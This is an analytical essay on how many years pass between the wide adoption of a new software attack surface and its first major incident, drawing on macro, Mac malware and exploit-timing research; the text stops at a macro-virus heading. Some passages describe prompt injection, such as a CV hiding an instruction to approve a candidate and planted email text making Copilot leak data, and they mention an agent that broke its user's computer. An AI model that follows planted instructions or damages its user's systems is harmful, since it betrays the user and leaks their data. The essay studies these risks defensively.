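# How long after adoption new software attack surfaces produce their first major incident

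## What the lag is and how to measure it

When a new kind of software comes into wide use, strangers gain new ways to reach the computers that run it. For example, a word processor that runs programs stored inside documents will also run a stranger's program, and anyone online can connect to a camera that accepts all connections from the internet. An attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can feed input to a system or make it act. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *attack surface*, also includes the points where an attacker can take data out. The lag is the time between a technology's wide adoption and the first large attack through its attack surface, and it often lasts years.

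A vulnerability is a defect, which NIST defines as a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger (*vulnerability*). An attack surface can be dangerous without one. For example, a program inside a document may wipe the reader's files using only the powers its designers meant it to have. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, in line with the US government definition reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Worm* entry. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that an attacker controls from a central server and can order to flood one target, according to Cisco's *What Is the Difference*. Worms and botnets are two ways a single weakness can lead to a hundred thousand victims.

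Forecasters need to know the typical lag to judge how strongly a period without major incidents suggests that a technology is safe. The technology may be safe, or attackers may not have started on it yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks a technology is equally likely to be safe, with a 2% chance of a first major incident in any year, or exposed, with a 20% chance. (The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the first major incident happens, given that it has not happened yet.) The probability of five years without a major incident is 0.90 if the technology is safe and 0.33 if it is exposed, so after five such years the forecaster should put the probability that it is safe at about 73%. But if attackers typically leave even an exposed technology alone for its first five years, the forecaster should have expected those years to be quiet either way and has learned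 almost nothing about whether the technology is safe.

The lag can only be estimated from past cases. A base rate is how often, or how soon, an outcome occurred in a group of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The reference class has to include technologies that have had no major incident by the date of counting, which a list of famous disasters would leave out. Each of these technologies is a censored case, meaning that its lag is known to exceed a certain length, but not by how much. Survival statistics has methods for including such cases in the calculation.

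SQL injection went years without a major wave of incidents, and that quiet period misled people. In this attack, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recalled that people first described the attack in the 1990s and that it peaked around 2010. By then many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. The post is about prompt injection, in which an AI system reads planted text and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. In the post's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's language model to approve the candidate. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them, so David C doubts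 that anyone will ever fix the weakness completely, and warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow.

Prompt injection does more damage when the model can act. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, describes an extensive academic literature on attacks against AI systems and agents but relatively few documented incidents in real operation. The paper attributes this gap to attackers preferring cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. If so, attackers have mostly not started, and the low number of incidents does not show that agents are safe. But the studies behind this explanation date from 2023 and 2024, before agents had spread far, so they are weak evidence of what attackers prefer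 in late 2026.

### Starting dates and end dates

The lag can be measured between different start and end dates. The start date can be the technology's first release, the first proof of concept, or widespread adoption. A proof of concept is a demonstration that an attack works, made without harming a real victim. Widespread adoption is the date by which about 10% of the intended users or organisations had the technology. The end date can be the first exploitation in the wild or the first major incident. The first exploitation in the wild is the earliest documented use of the attack surface against real victims, whatever the damage, while the first major incident requires setting a minimum size.

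Parcel, a product invented for this example, is an add-on that opens email attachments automatically. Its maker releases it in January 2001. In January 2004 a researcher shows at a conference that a doctored attachment can take over a computer through Parcel. In January 2005, 10% of office workers have Parcel. In January 2007 a thief uses the researcher's method to steal passwords from one accounting firm, and in January 2010 a worm spreads through Parcel to 300,000 computers.

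| Clock starts at | First exploitation in the wild (2007) | First major incident (2010) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First release (2001) | 6 years | 9 years |
| First proof of concept (2004) | 3 years | 6 years |
| Widespread adoption (2005) | 2 years | 5 years |

Two writers can correctly report that attackers took nine years and two years to target Parcel if they measure the lag differently. It would therefore be a mistake to compare nine years for one technology with two years for another without checking that both were measured the same way. This mistake is easy to make when the figures come from different sources.

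The cut-off for adoption changes the result nearly as much. If 1% of office workers had Parcel in January 2002 and 25% in January 2008, the lag to the major incident is eight years by the first cut-off and two by the second. By the 25% cut-off, the lag to the first exploitation is minus one year, because the theft at the accounting firm came before the adoption date. Negative lags are legitimate, and dropping them would make attackers seem slower than they were. The 10% cut-off is arbitrary, so it makes sense to rerun any result with 1% and 25%. Deciding who counts as an "intended user" also takes judgement. If the group were everyone who owns a computer instead of office workers, Parcel would reach 10% later and its lag would shrink.

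For forecasting, the lag is best measured from widespread adoption to the first major incident. Release is a poor starting point because a product with forty users offers an attacker almost nothing, and a technology can stay in that state for a decade. Starting at release also guarantees some delay, since no attack can hit 100,000 devices before that many exist. The date of a proof of concept depends on when researchers took an interest, which was before release for some technologies and after the damage for others. A major incident is a more reliable end point than the first exploitation in the wild, because a worm on 300,000 machines is hard to miss, while the first recorded exploitation is only the earliest small crime that someone noticed and wrote down, and the true first may be years older. The drawback is that adoption dates usually come from surveys or sales figures and are seldom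 more precise than a year.

Security researchers use a related measure, the honeymoon period, which is the time from a software release to the first public report of an exploitable vulnerability in it. If the 2004 talk was the first such report, Parcel's honeymoon period lasted three years and ended before any user had been harmed.

### What makes an incident major

A first major incident is the first real event that passes at least one of four thresholds: 100,000 devices or accounts affected, 5% of all installations affected, 100 organisations affected, or $10 million in documented losses. These thresholds are conventions, and others would also be reasonable. Two of them closely resemble thresholds in official rules.

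A memo from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies to treat a breach as a major incident when it exposes the personal data of 100,000 or more people. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out how banks, insurers and other financial firms must classify failures and attacks in their computer systems. It uses the same number for affected clients, along with a relative threshold of 10% of the clients of the service, because, according to its preamble, an incident at a very large firm can hurt many people and still stay under a percentage threshold. The same reasoning supports using both an absolute threshold of 100,000 installations and a relative threshold of 5% here. The 5% threshold is easier to reach below two million installations, and the 100,000 threshold is easier to reach above that.

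The European thresholds apply to one firm at a time, so the Commission can set its loss threshold as low as 100,000 euros. The loss threshold used here covers all victims of a technology and must be much higher, or the first successful fraud of any size would qualify. The Commission also requires that an incident affect critical services and either involve an intruder gaining access that may lead to data losses or meet at least two of the other thresholds. Here, one threshold is enough, because historical records seldom cover more than one, and a stricter rule would exclude old cases whose records are incomplete.

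The absolute marks tend to give very popular technologies short lags, a weakness that matters for forecasting. For a technology with a billion users, 100,000 accounts are 0.01% of the total, so it can have its "first major incident" while nearly all its users notice nothing. A higher category, the severe incident, helps separate these events from the ones most people worry about. It covers events with at least $1 billion in documented loss.

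### How official bodies define AI incidents

Definitions of AI incidents are based on the kind of harm and mostly don't set numerical thresholds. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) contains the definitions that the OECD adopted after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. It defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. (This meaning of "hazard" is unrelated to the statistical term "hazard rate".) The two more severe categories are the serious incident, which involves a death or comparably grave harm,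 and the disaster, which disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

Under the OECD's scheme, a proof of concept against an AI agent is a hazard, and its first exploitation in the wild is normally an incident. The *Glossary Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defines an incident more broadly, as anything that "actually or potentially" endangers a system or its data. An attack that a filter stops before it does harm is therefore a hazard for the OECD and an incident for CISA, so a count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

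The European Union's AI Act defines "serious incident" in terms close to the OECD's. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act leaves "incident" undefined and sets no threshold for when a disruption of infrastructure is serious. It recommends considering the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm. It gives few figures, one of which is that harm to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price to count as serious.

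These definitions and the four marks above can classify the same event differently. One death caused by a faulty medical AI is a serious incident in the EU but falls far short of a major incident here. An attack that froze the computers of 200 water utilities for two days, until staff restored everything from backups, would be a major incident here because it hit 200 organisations. In the EU, it would be a serious incident only if it also did another listed kind of harm, because the clause on infrastructure requires the disruption to be irreversible as well as serious. The definitions differ because a regulator wants to hear early about any grave harm, while a forecaster wants to date when attacks on a technology reached a certain size.

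Forecasters also can't rely on the EU's reporting duty for data yet. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the duty applies to providers of high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments to the Act have delayed the underlying high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. Many ordinary agents may fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

### The notice test

Numerical thresholds don't work without reliable counts. For older cases, the number of infected machines is often a guess that later writers copied from one another, and estimates of loss can differ by a factor of ten depending on whether they include staff time. Companies that settle quietly publish no figures. An alternative, the notice test, avoids counting by defining an incident as major if several large international news organisations covered it as a main story or a government issued an emergency response.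 Similarly, the European Commission's financial rules treat media coverage of an incident as one sign of damage to a firm's reputation, though that is a far lower bar than a main story in several international outlets.

People who disagree about a forecast can settle it with the notice test by checking a newspaper archive. But the result depends on editors' choices as well as on attacks. Newspapers in the 1980s had hardly any technology reporters, so a worm was less likely to be covered, while in 2026 a modest accident with an AI agent can make headlines because it involves AI. The test will therefore tend to lengthen the measured lags of old technologies and shorten those of agents, which distorts the comparison a forecaster most wants to make. The date is fairly reliable when the numerical marks and the notice test give the same year. When they are years apart, it is better to report both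 dates than to average them.

### Three kinds of agent incident

For most older technologies, an attack clearly means that somebody abuses the software to harm the people who run it. With AI agents, "attack" could mean three things.

In the first kind of incident, the agent as target, someone attacks an agent. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite a proof of concept in which security testers planted instructions in an email and got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to give up sensitive data without the user's knowledge. In the second, the agent as tool, someone uses an agent to attack others, for instance by having it write and send deceptive emails to chosen victims. In the third, the agent acting alone, an agent does harm without an attacker. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to its user's machine that changed the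 system until the computer no longer worked. An incident can be of both the first and second kinds, as when an attacker hijacks one company's agent and uses it to attack other companies.

The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes deliberate misuse, malfunction and the interaction of several agents. Official counts of AI incidents therefore mix these three kinds, and anyone comparing the counts with the history of other software has to separate the three kinds first.

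A base rate from past attack surfaces applies most directly to attacks on agents, because macros, browser plug-ins and internet-connected cameras were also targets. It applies less well to attacks that use agents as tools. The victims of those attacks may not have adopted agents, and the weakness exploited may be twenty years old, so the relevant adoption is by attackers, which no survey measures. The base rate applies least well to harm that agents cause on their own, because the historical lag comes from attackers waiting, and these incidents have no attacker. Such accidents can begin on the first day of use, and their number should grow with how many agents are running and how much their owners allow them to do.

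## Why attackers may wait: theories of incentive and skill

Criminals who attack computers in bulk usually already have a method that earns them money. A new technology has to pay better before they turn to it, and they may have to learn new skills first. Researchers in computer security and criminology have used this reasoning to predict when attacks on a new target will start. Their theories predict waits of different lengths, but depend on things a forecaster can look up, such as market shares and the prices of attack tools.

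### When a rarer platform becomes worth attacking

In the 2000s, malware was common on Windows computers and rare on Macs. O'Donnell (2008) used game theory in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* to predict when that would change. The model assumes that everyone except Mac users runs antivirus software, that every computer is worth the same to attackers, and that switching platforms costs them nothing.

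Let f be the Mac's share of all computers and p the share of attacks that antivirus software stops on Windows. An attack written for Macs can succeed on a fraction f of all computers. An attack written for Windows can reach a fraction 1 − f, but it succeeds on only (1 − p)(1 − f). The attacker should therefore prefer Macs when

f > (1 − p)(1 − f), or equivalently f/(1 − f) > 1 − p.

Solving for f gives a threshold of (1 − p)/(2 − p). O'Donnell set p at 80%, which makes the threshold 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. David Harley, in WeLiveSecurity's *Mac Musings* (2009), quotes the prediction as "1/6th of the market for client systems" and doubts that game theory can justify so exact a figure. The threshold does depend heavily on p:

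| Share of attacks stopped on Windows (p) | Mac share at which attackers should switch |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

So a newcomer can become the better target without gaining users, because the old platform's defences improve. The newcomer's own defences raise the threshold. If they stopped half of all attacks on Macs, it would rise from 17% to 29%.

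The model does not include time, so it yields a lag only when combined with a growth rate. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) cites estimates that the Mac's share of new computer sales rose from 7.4% in early 2009 to 9.7% in late 2010. At that pace, Macs would have needed about five years to get from 10%, the mark for widespread adoption, to 17%. The hazard rate should be close to zero during those years and then jump.

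Flashback, a malicious program that infected about 700,000 Macs in April 2012, came too early to fit this prediction. Macs then made up about 11% of computers, as Rik Farrow noted in ;login:'s *Musings* (2012). Flashback infected about seven times the 100,000 devices that mark a major incident. According to the NZ Herald, the security company Symantec estimated that it earned its makers up to $10,000 a day from advertising clicks, or about 1.4 cents per infected Mac.

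A different measure of market share would fit the model better. TUAW also cites a count of visits to popular websites in February 2011, which put Macs at between 11.7% and 17.6% in the United States, Canada and several European countries. By that count, Macs were near or over the threshold in some rich countries a year before Flashback.

O'Donnell blamed the value of p. He told Andy Greenberg in an April 2012 Forbes article (reproduced by MacSurfer) that antivirus software had become more effective than he had assumed. Greenberg put the worst score from a recent antivirus test, 93%, into the equation and got a threshold of 6.5%. I think this correction lowers the threshold too much, since Macs had passed 6.5% of sales by early 2009, and attackers should then have moved three years before Flashback. The best score in the same test, 99.7%, gives a threshold so low that almost any product on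 sale would pass it.

Attackers also moved gradually, where a threshold implies a sudden switch. ADTmag's *Macs Vulnerable to Malware* (2008) cites a report by the security firm Sophos that criminal gangs first went after Mac users' money in 2007. In 2011 a fake antivirus program, MacDefender, stole credit card details from a number of Mac users. O'Donnell commented in Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* that people were "testing the waters". Even in 2015 the flood had not come. The analyst Rich Mogull, whom MacDailyNews' *As Apple's Mac market share surges, hackers take aim at OS X* (2015) quotes, reckoned that all the malware ever seen for the Mac's OS X system amounted to less than an hour's worth of Windows malware. (That compares numbers of malicious programs. One program can have 700,000 victims.)

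The model probably needs to include the cost of switching to Macs, which O'Donnell admitted leaving out. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reports that criminals could buy ready-made Windows malware but had to build their own tools for Macs. The Windows malware supply chain, with its specialist exploit writers, kit makers and botnet operators, took twenty years to develop, according to SecurityWeek's *Don't Panic Over Latest Mac Malware Story*. If k is the cost of learning to attack Macs, as a fraction of what an attacker would earn by compromising every computer in the world with one attack, the threshold becomes (1 − p + k)/(2 − p). With p at 93% and k at 5%, the threshold is 11%, which matches Flashback. But nobody has measured k, and the 5% was chosen to produce this match.

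The model works worst for attackers who don't want money. Harley recalls that virus writers targeted Macs more before OS X, when Macs were rarer, because most virus writers were then hobbyists. Farrow describes SabPub, a program used in 2012 to spy on selected Mac users. Market share hardly matters to an attacker who is after particular people. The model is also hard to apply to technologies that don't compete with an older one. For these, f has to be the technology's share of everything the attacker could attack, and an email add-on used by 10% of office workers may be a tiny part of that.

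### Attackers who reuse old exploits

An exploit is a piece of code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Writing a reliable one is expensive, and keeping it working afterwards is cheap. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from this difference in cost. Their attacker keeps using an old exploit while owners slowly patch their machines, and pays for a new one only when the old one's earnings have fallen far enough. The best time to switch is

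T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × M],

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r the revenue per machine, M the number of machines that only the new exploit can reach, λ the rate at which owners patch, and δ the attacker's discount rate, which measures how much less later income is worth. The formula holds when the expression in square brackets is at least 1.

Attackers wait longer when an exploit costs more to write, and less when each victim yields more or the exploit reaches more new victims. A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches nobody new, so attackers should seldom bother to write one. They should attack a technology sooner if older methods can't reach its users. As C approaches zero, the reason to wait disappears, so anything that makes exploits cheaper to write, as AI models may, should shorten the lag. Faster patching lengthens the wait in this formula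 because the new exploit also loses effectiveness at rate λ. This effect would not apply to a new technology that nobody patches.

Allodi and colleagues derive a wait of more than 100 days, but they take the discount rate from general economics, and criminals may be far less patient. Their data are more informative. They used Symantec's records from more than a million computers, with up to three years of attacks on each, and compared successive attacks on similar machines. The second attack became more likely to use a new vulnerability than the old one only when the two were about 800 days apart. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. Attackers did exploit two vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7, an apparent exception, but the code for the second was nearly a copy of the first and so took almost no work to develop.

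These results fit the theory but don't prove it, since the model explains only about 10% of the variation in the number of attacked machines. Allodi and colleagues also consider that very few people may have the skill to write exploits, or that criminals may struggle to find suppliers for the parts of an attack. If attackers are waiting for their old income to run out, the wait should end gradually. But if the delay comes from a shortage of skill, one capable person can end it for all attackers by selling them a tool.

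*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) studies the exploit trade in a Russian criminal market from 2010 to 2017. The sample covers 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities, all in software from Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle. The median gap between new exploits for the same vendor's software was 175 days. A quarter of the gaps were 62 days or shorter, and a quarter were 401 days or longer. The median exploit first went on sale 93 days after the vulnerability was published, and this delay shrank by about 30% a year. More expensive exploit packages were less likely to lead to large-scale attacks, as a theory based on costs would predict.

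All these delays concern familiar software, for which criminals already had tools, customers and experience. Criminals have none of these at first for a new kind of attack surface, so a few months is more plausibly a minimum for the lag than an estimate of it. Attackers' need to learn how to exploit new software may also help explain its honeymoon period.

The sale of a tool is also a better warning sign than a proof of concept. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) examined 114 vulnerabilities from more than 90 exploit kits (packages that attack visitors to a web page). Symantec had recorded real attacks on 76% of them, compared with 4% of vulnerabilities that had only a public proof of concept and 2% of the rest. The difference may partly reflect kit makers choosing vulnerabilities that criminals already exploit. The Mac's history is a single case,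 but it fits the pattern. A kit for building web pages that steal Mac users' passwords appeared in 2011, about a year before Flashback.

The work-averse model covers mass attackers but not spies or others who pursue a few chosen victims. It partly covers hobbyists, since Allodi and colleagues allow revenue to include status on hacker forums. But an attacker who wants status has reason to attack a new platform first, because the status earned is highest while everyone else is still waiting.

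### The crime harvest and the slow arrival of protection

Criminologists have described a similar delay outside computing. In *Future Imperfect* (winter 2001/02), Ekblom uses Ken Pease's term "crime harvest" for what follows when companies design products, such as mobile phones, without thinking about crime. The product spreads, criminals find uses for it, and the makers then try to add protection. The damage can continue long after that. Ekblom argues in *Gearing Up Against Crime* that old products stay in use for years and that added protection never works as efficiently as protection built in from the start.

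The theory predicts the order of events but not their timing. In one of Ekblom's examples, burglaries rose within weeks of a borough introducing wheelie bins, because thieves climbed on the bins to get over garden walls and hid loot in them, which took no skill. In another, a satellite television company lost revenue only after a mathematics student had cracked its security code and spread the method on the internet. The losses could not begin until someone had the skill to crack the code, but once the method was published, others no longer needed that skill. Testing products against attack before release, as British insurers did with new cars, could delay or prevent such crime.

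Unlike the two economic models, this one doesn't assume that attackers seek profit, and Ekblom's examples include vandalism. Its weakness is that almost no evidence could count against it, because a product that has had no crime wave may still have one later. The examples also all come from products that had crime waves.

Elovici and Rokach (2014), in *Reaction to New Security Threat Class*, tried to measure how long protection takes to arrive. They searched publications and patents from 1990 to 2012 for five kinds of threat: phishing, SQL injection, botnets, distributed denial of service (many machines flooding one target) and advanced persistent threats (long intrusions by well-funded groups). For each, they compared the date of the first report with that of the first patent application that mentioned it.

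| Threat | First report | First patent application | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced persistent threat | 2006 | 2008 | 2 |
| Distributed denial of service | 1999 | 2001 | 2 |
| Botnet | 1999 | 2004 | 5 |
| SQL injection | 1998 | 2004 | 6 |
| Phishing | 1987 | 2004 | 17 |

Scientists usually published within a year or two of the first report. Elovici and Rokach assume that a product takes at least another year after the patent application, and conclude that systems may lack good protection for at least two to three years. But the median time to a patent in their table is five years, so the same reasoning gives about six. The dates are also shaky. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the first phishing incident in 1996, which would cut the 17-year gap for phishing to eight.

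Patents are also a poor measure of protection. Elovici and Rokach write that proper design of a web application easily prevents SQL injection, so website owners didn't need to wait for a patented product. The study also doesn't show when attackers struck, because they found no reliable figures on incidents or damage. If attackers mostly used the unprotected years, the hazard rate should be highest early and fall as protection spreads. SQL injection is a reason not to rely on that pattern, because Elovici and Rokach still described it as one of the most common attacks on web applications almost ten years after the first patent application.

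## What large vulnerability datasets show

If attackers need time to learn a new target, the delay should appear in public databases of software flaws. Researchers have used them to measure honeymoon periods and the time to exploit, which is the time between the public report of a flaw and the first known attack using it. Both typically last days or months.

### The honeymoon effect

Users report most of a new program's bugs soon after release, and the reports decline as the maker fixes the easy ones. If security flaws followed the same pattern, attackers would find them fastest in the first weeks. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) tested this on 700 releases, including minor updates, of 38 popular software packages. The sample included every version of the main operating systems and browsers, plus server and desktop programs from lists of the most downloaded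 and purchased software.

Clark and colleagues took release dates from public databases, product announcements and press releases. For the flaws, they combined the US government's vulnerability database with more than 200,000 bulletins from seven security information providers, and kept only flaws for which someone had demonstrated a working exploit. They counted a flaw as disclosed on the first day a recognised source made information about it freely available. The disclosures run from January 1999 to January 2008.

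For each release, they divided the time from release to the first flaw by the time from the first flaw to the second. A program whose first flaw became public after 90 days and second 60 days later has a ratio of 1.5. Because both intervals come from the same software, the ratio compares good and bad programs more fairly than the number of days does.

The median honeymoon period was 110 days, with a range from one day to more than three years. In 431 releases (62%), it was longer than the interval between the first and second flaws. The median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54, rising to 1.8 for major releases. If flaws became public at a constant rate, either interval would be equally likely to be longer, so the share would be 50% and the median ratio 1. If the easy flaws came out first, as is usual for bugs, both figures would be lower still. The results contradict that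 pattern, but the effect is moderate, and the share for single years varied between 49% and 71%.

Clark and colleagues think the reason is familiarity, since finding the first flaw teaches attackers where and how to look for the next. Their best evidence comes from reused code. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a release also affected earlier versions, so people had already overlooked it at least once and it can't have been easy to find. The median ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in code new to that release as when it was in old code. Windows XP had 28 reported vulnerabilities in its first year and 119 in a year when it was about six years old, although more people were probably looking by then.

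Familiarity isn't the only possible explanation. If flaws always became public in pairs, one day apart, nearly every release would have a long first interval and a short second one, even if attackers learned nothing. The result also depends on which flaws count. Some releases shipped with a flaw that was already public from an earlier version. When Clark and colleagues include these, the median honeymoon falls to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, the value for a constant rate. Leaving them out makes sense for a new kind of attack surface, which has no earlier version to inherit public flaws from.

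The reported medians also look inconsistent. The median ratio is 1.23 for open-source releases and 1.48 for closed-source ones, but 1.54 for all releases together. The median of a whole group can't be higher than the medians of both its parts. The two parts contain 508 and 171 releases, which leaves out 21 of the 700 in total. Those 21 could explain the discrepancy only if at least 11 of them had ratios of 1.54 or more and at most ten of the other 679 had ratios between their own group's median and 1.54. A calculation error seems more likely, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

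The 700 releases average about 18 per package, so most were new versions of products that attackers already knew. The 110-day figure therefore applies better to a new version of Firefox than to the first web browser. The finding on reused code suggests that an entirely new technology should have a longer honeymoon, unless it reuses old code. Attackers can use what they already know about Linux against a camera that runs it, for example.

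Clark, Blaze and Smith, in *Blood in the Water*, looked for the same effect outside ordinary software, with very little data. They counted published attacks on Needham-Schroeder, a family of protocols for setting up secure communication, and found one in 1995, four in 1996 and four in 1997. For hash functions, which condense a file into a short fingerprint, they describe a long quiet period followed by a rapid series of attack papers. Their evidence on virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer) includes three releases of VMware products, each with a longer first interval than second. They call this a "cursory initial analysis". Counts of papers measure academic interest, and a few examples chosen because they had waves of attacks can't show how often such waves occur.

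### Attacks before disclosure

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before the public knows about it, which is called a zero-day attack. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched for such attacks in records of the program files that 11 million computers with Symantec security software had downloaded since February 2008. They checked whether malicious files known to exploit particular flaws had appeared in these records before the flaws became public.

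The study found 18 flaws that were exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a mean of 312 days and a median of eight months. In that time, attacks on 15 of the flaws reached fewer than 1,000 computers each, and attacks on only two reached more than 100,000, the threshold for a major incident. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. So an attack surface can first be exploited in the wild many months before a large incident, and publicity may attract the mass attackers.

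The durations are probably too short. The earliest files for the two largest attacks date from 5 and 13 February 2008, about when the records begin, so those attacks may have started earlier. The method also missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported, often because the malware changed its files from one victim to the next.

Flaws can stay secret for much longer than the four years these records cover. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group of developers. They estimate that a flaw stays secret for an average of 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter become public within 1.51 years, and a quarter stay secret for more than 9.5. Over half of the flaws were still secret when the data ended, so the average depends on a statistical model. Outsiders find only about 5.7% of a given stockpile of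 zero-day flaws within a year.

The exploit developers needed a median of 22 days to write a working exploit after finding a flaw, so for people this skilled, writing the exploit accounts for little of a delay that lasts years. If an attack surface goes years without a major incident, such people have probably either not worked on it or found flaws and kept them secret.

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, studied well-funded groups, many linked to states, that run long intrusions. They used more than 500 reports on 86 groups to date the first use of 118 flaws between 2008 and early 2020, then ran a survival analysis to track how many flaws remained unexploited over time. The groups first used about 40% of the flaws before publication and another 27% within a month after it. About 10% went unused for more than a year. Of the 162 campaigns that exploited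 any software flaw, 119 used only flaws that were already public. The dates are accurate only to the month, and a report may describe a campaign later than the first, so some flaws were probably used earlier than the analysis suggests.

### Attacks after disclosure

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence, drawn from open records on 3,758 exploited flaws as of 3 November 2026. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found disclosure dates for 98% of the flaws, patch dates for only 15.7%, and no dates for when someone told the software's maker. For 2,389 flaws, evidence of exploitation appeared after disclosure, with a median delay of 298 days. The middle half of these delays ranged from 28 days to 3.6 years. For 69 flaws, the evidence appeared a median of 4.3 days before disclosure.

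The 298 days largely reflect how long catalogues of exploited flaws take to list them. Of the 3,756 exploitation dates, 2,401 are the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and only 875 are first-hand observations, nearly all from honeypots (decoy machines that record attacks). A listing can come years after the first attack. CISA's catalogue, for example, started on 3 November 2021 with 287 flaws. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded such batches from the median, but a flaw listed on its own can also be old.

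These numbers change substantially when dating errors are corrected. In a first run, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates on which someone had published exploit code. Removing them cut the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. One catalogue also used each flaw's publication time where the listing date was missing. Keeping those dates would have raised the final count from 69 to 157.

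The delay before exploit code becomes public varies widely between datasets. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report a median of 610 days from disclosure. They also cite a 2020 study by Householder and colleagues that found a median of 2 days and a mean of 91.

Security companies publish much shorter times to exploit. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws that the firm VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026* from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports a mean time to exploit of about minus seven days, meaning attacks began on average about a week before the patch. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts the median time until CISA lists a flaw at five days.

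| Source | Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Public disclosure | First evidence of exploitation, mostly a catalogue listing | Median 298 days |
| Garrity | Publication of the flaw | First evidence of exploitation | Median 80 days |
| Rapid7 | Disclosure | Listing by CISA | Median 5 days |
| Kutscher | Release of the patch | Exploitation | Mean −7 days |

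These figures measure different things, so they can all be right. A mean is sensitive to extreme cases. For example, one flaw that attackers used 300 days before its patch cancels out ten that they used 30 days after. Rapid7's report concentrates on newly disclosed, severe flaws, and a sample of new flaws can't include any that attackers first exploit years later. One way to avoid that bias is to count exploitation only within a fixed period after publication, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) does in its study of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI.

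It is also unclear how much attackers have sped up. Google's mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024 and minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. But the share of newly exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication shows no steady trend. It was 23.6% in 2024 and about 29% in 2025, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026*, and 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 100 exploited zero-day flaws in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Garrity also found that attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, although far more flaws were being published.

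### How delays of days fit a lag of years

Suppose the worm in the Parcel example used a flaw that had become public only a month earlier. A study of time to exploit would record a delay of one month, while the lag from widespread adoption would still be five years. Similarly, attackers exploited Log4Shell on a large scale within days of its disclosure in 2021, although the flaw had been in the Log4j software for eight years.

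The datasets record flaws in particular products, so some attack surfaces hardly appear in them. Malicious programs inside documents often need no flaw, so there is nothing to list. A weakness in a website a company built for itself seldom gets an entry either.

Forecasters also can't use the studies of exploitation to estimate how likely a technology that has had no major incident is to stay that way, because the studies include only flaws that someone exploited. These are a small minority of all flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 newly exploited flaws to its list for every 100 flaws published.

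The datasets are more useful for explaining the delay before a first major incident. Skilled developers can turn a flaw into a working exploit within weeks, and attackers use many flaws within a month of publication. So if a technology goes years without a major incident, most of that time probably passed before a suitable flaw became public, or while attackers were still earning enough from older targets.

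## Macro viruses and browser plug-ins

A macro is a small program stored inside a document, normally to automate a chore such as formatting a table. Macro viruses exploit no software flaw and take very little skill to write, yet the first one to spread among real users appeared almost six years after the release of the product it attacked. Browser plug-ins, which let web pages run programs written for Java, ActiveX or Flash, appeared in the mid-1990s. Their first major incident took longer to arrive and is harder to date.

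### Word macros before Concept

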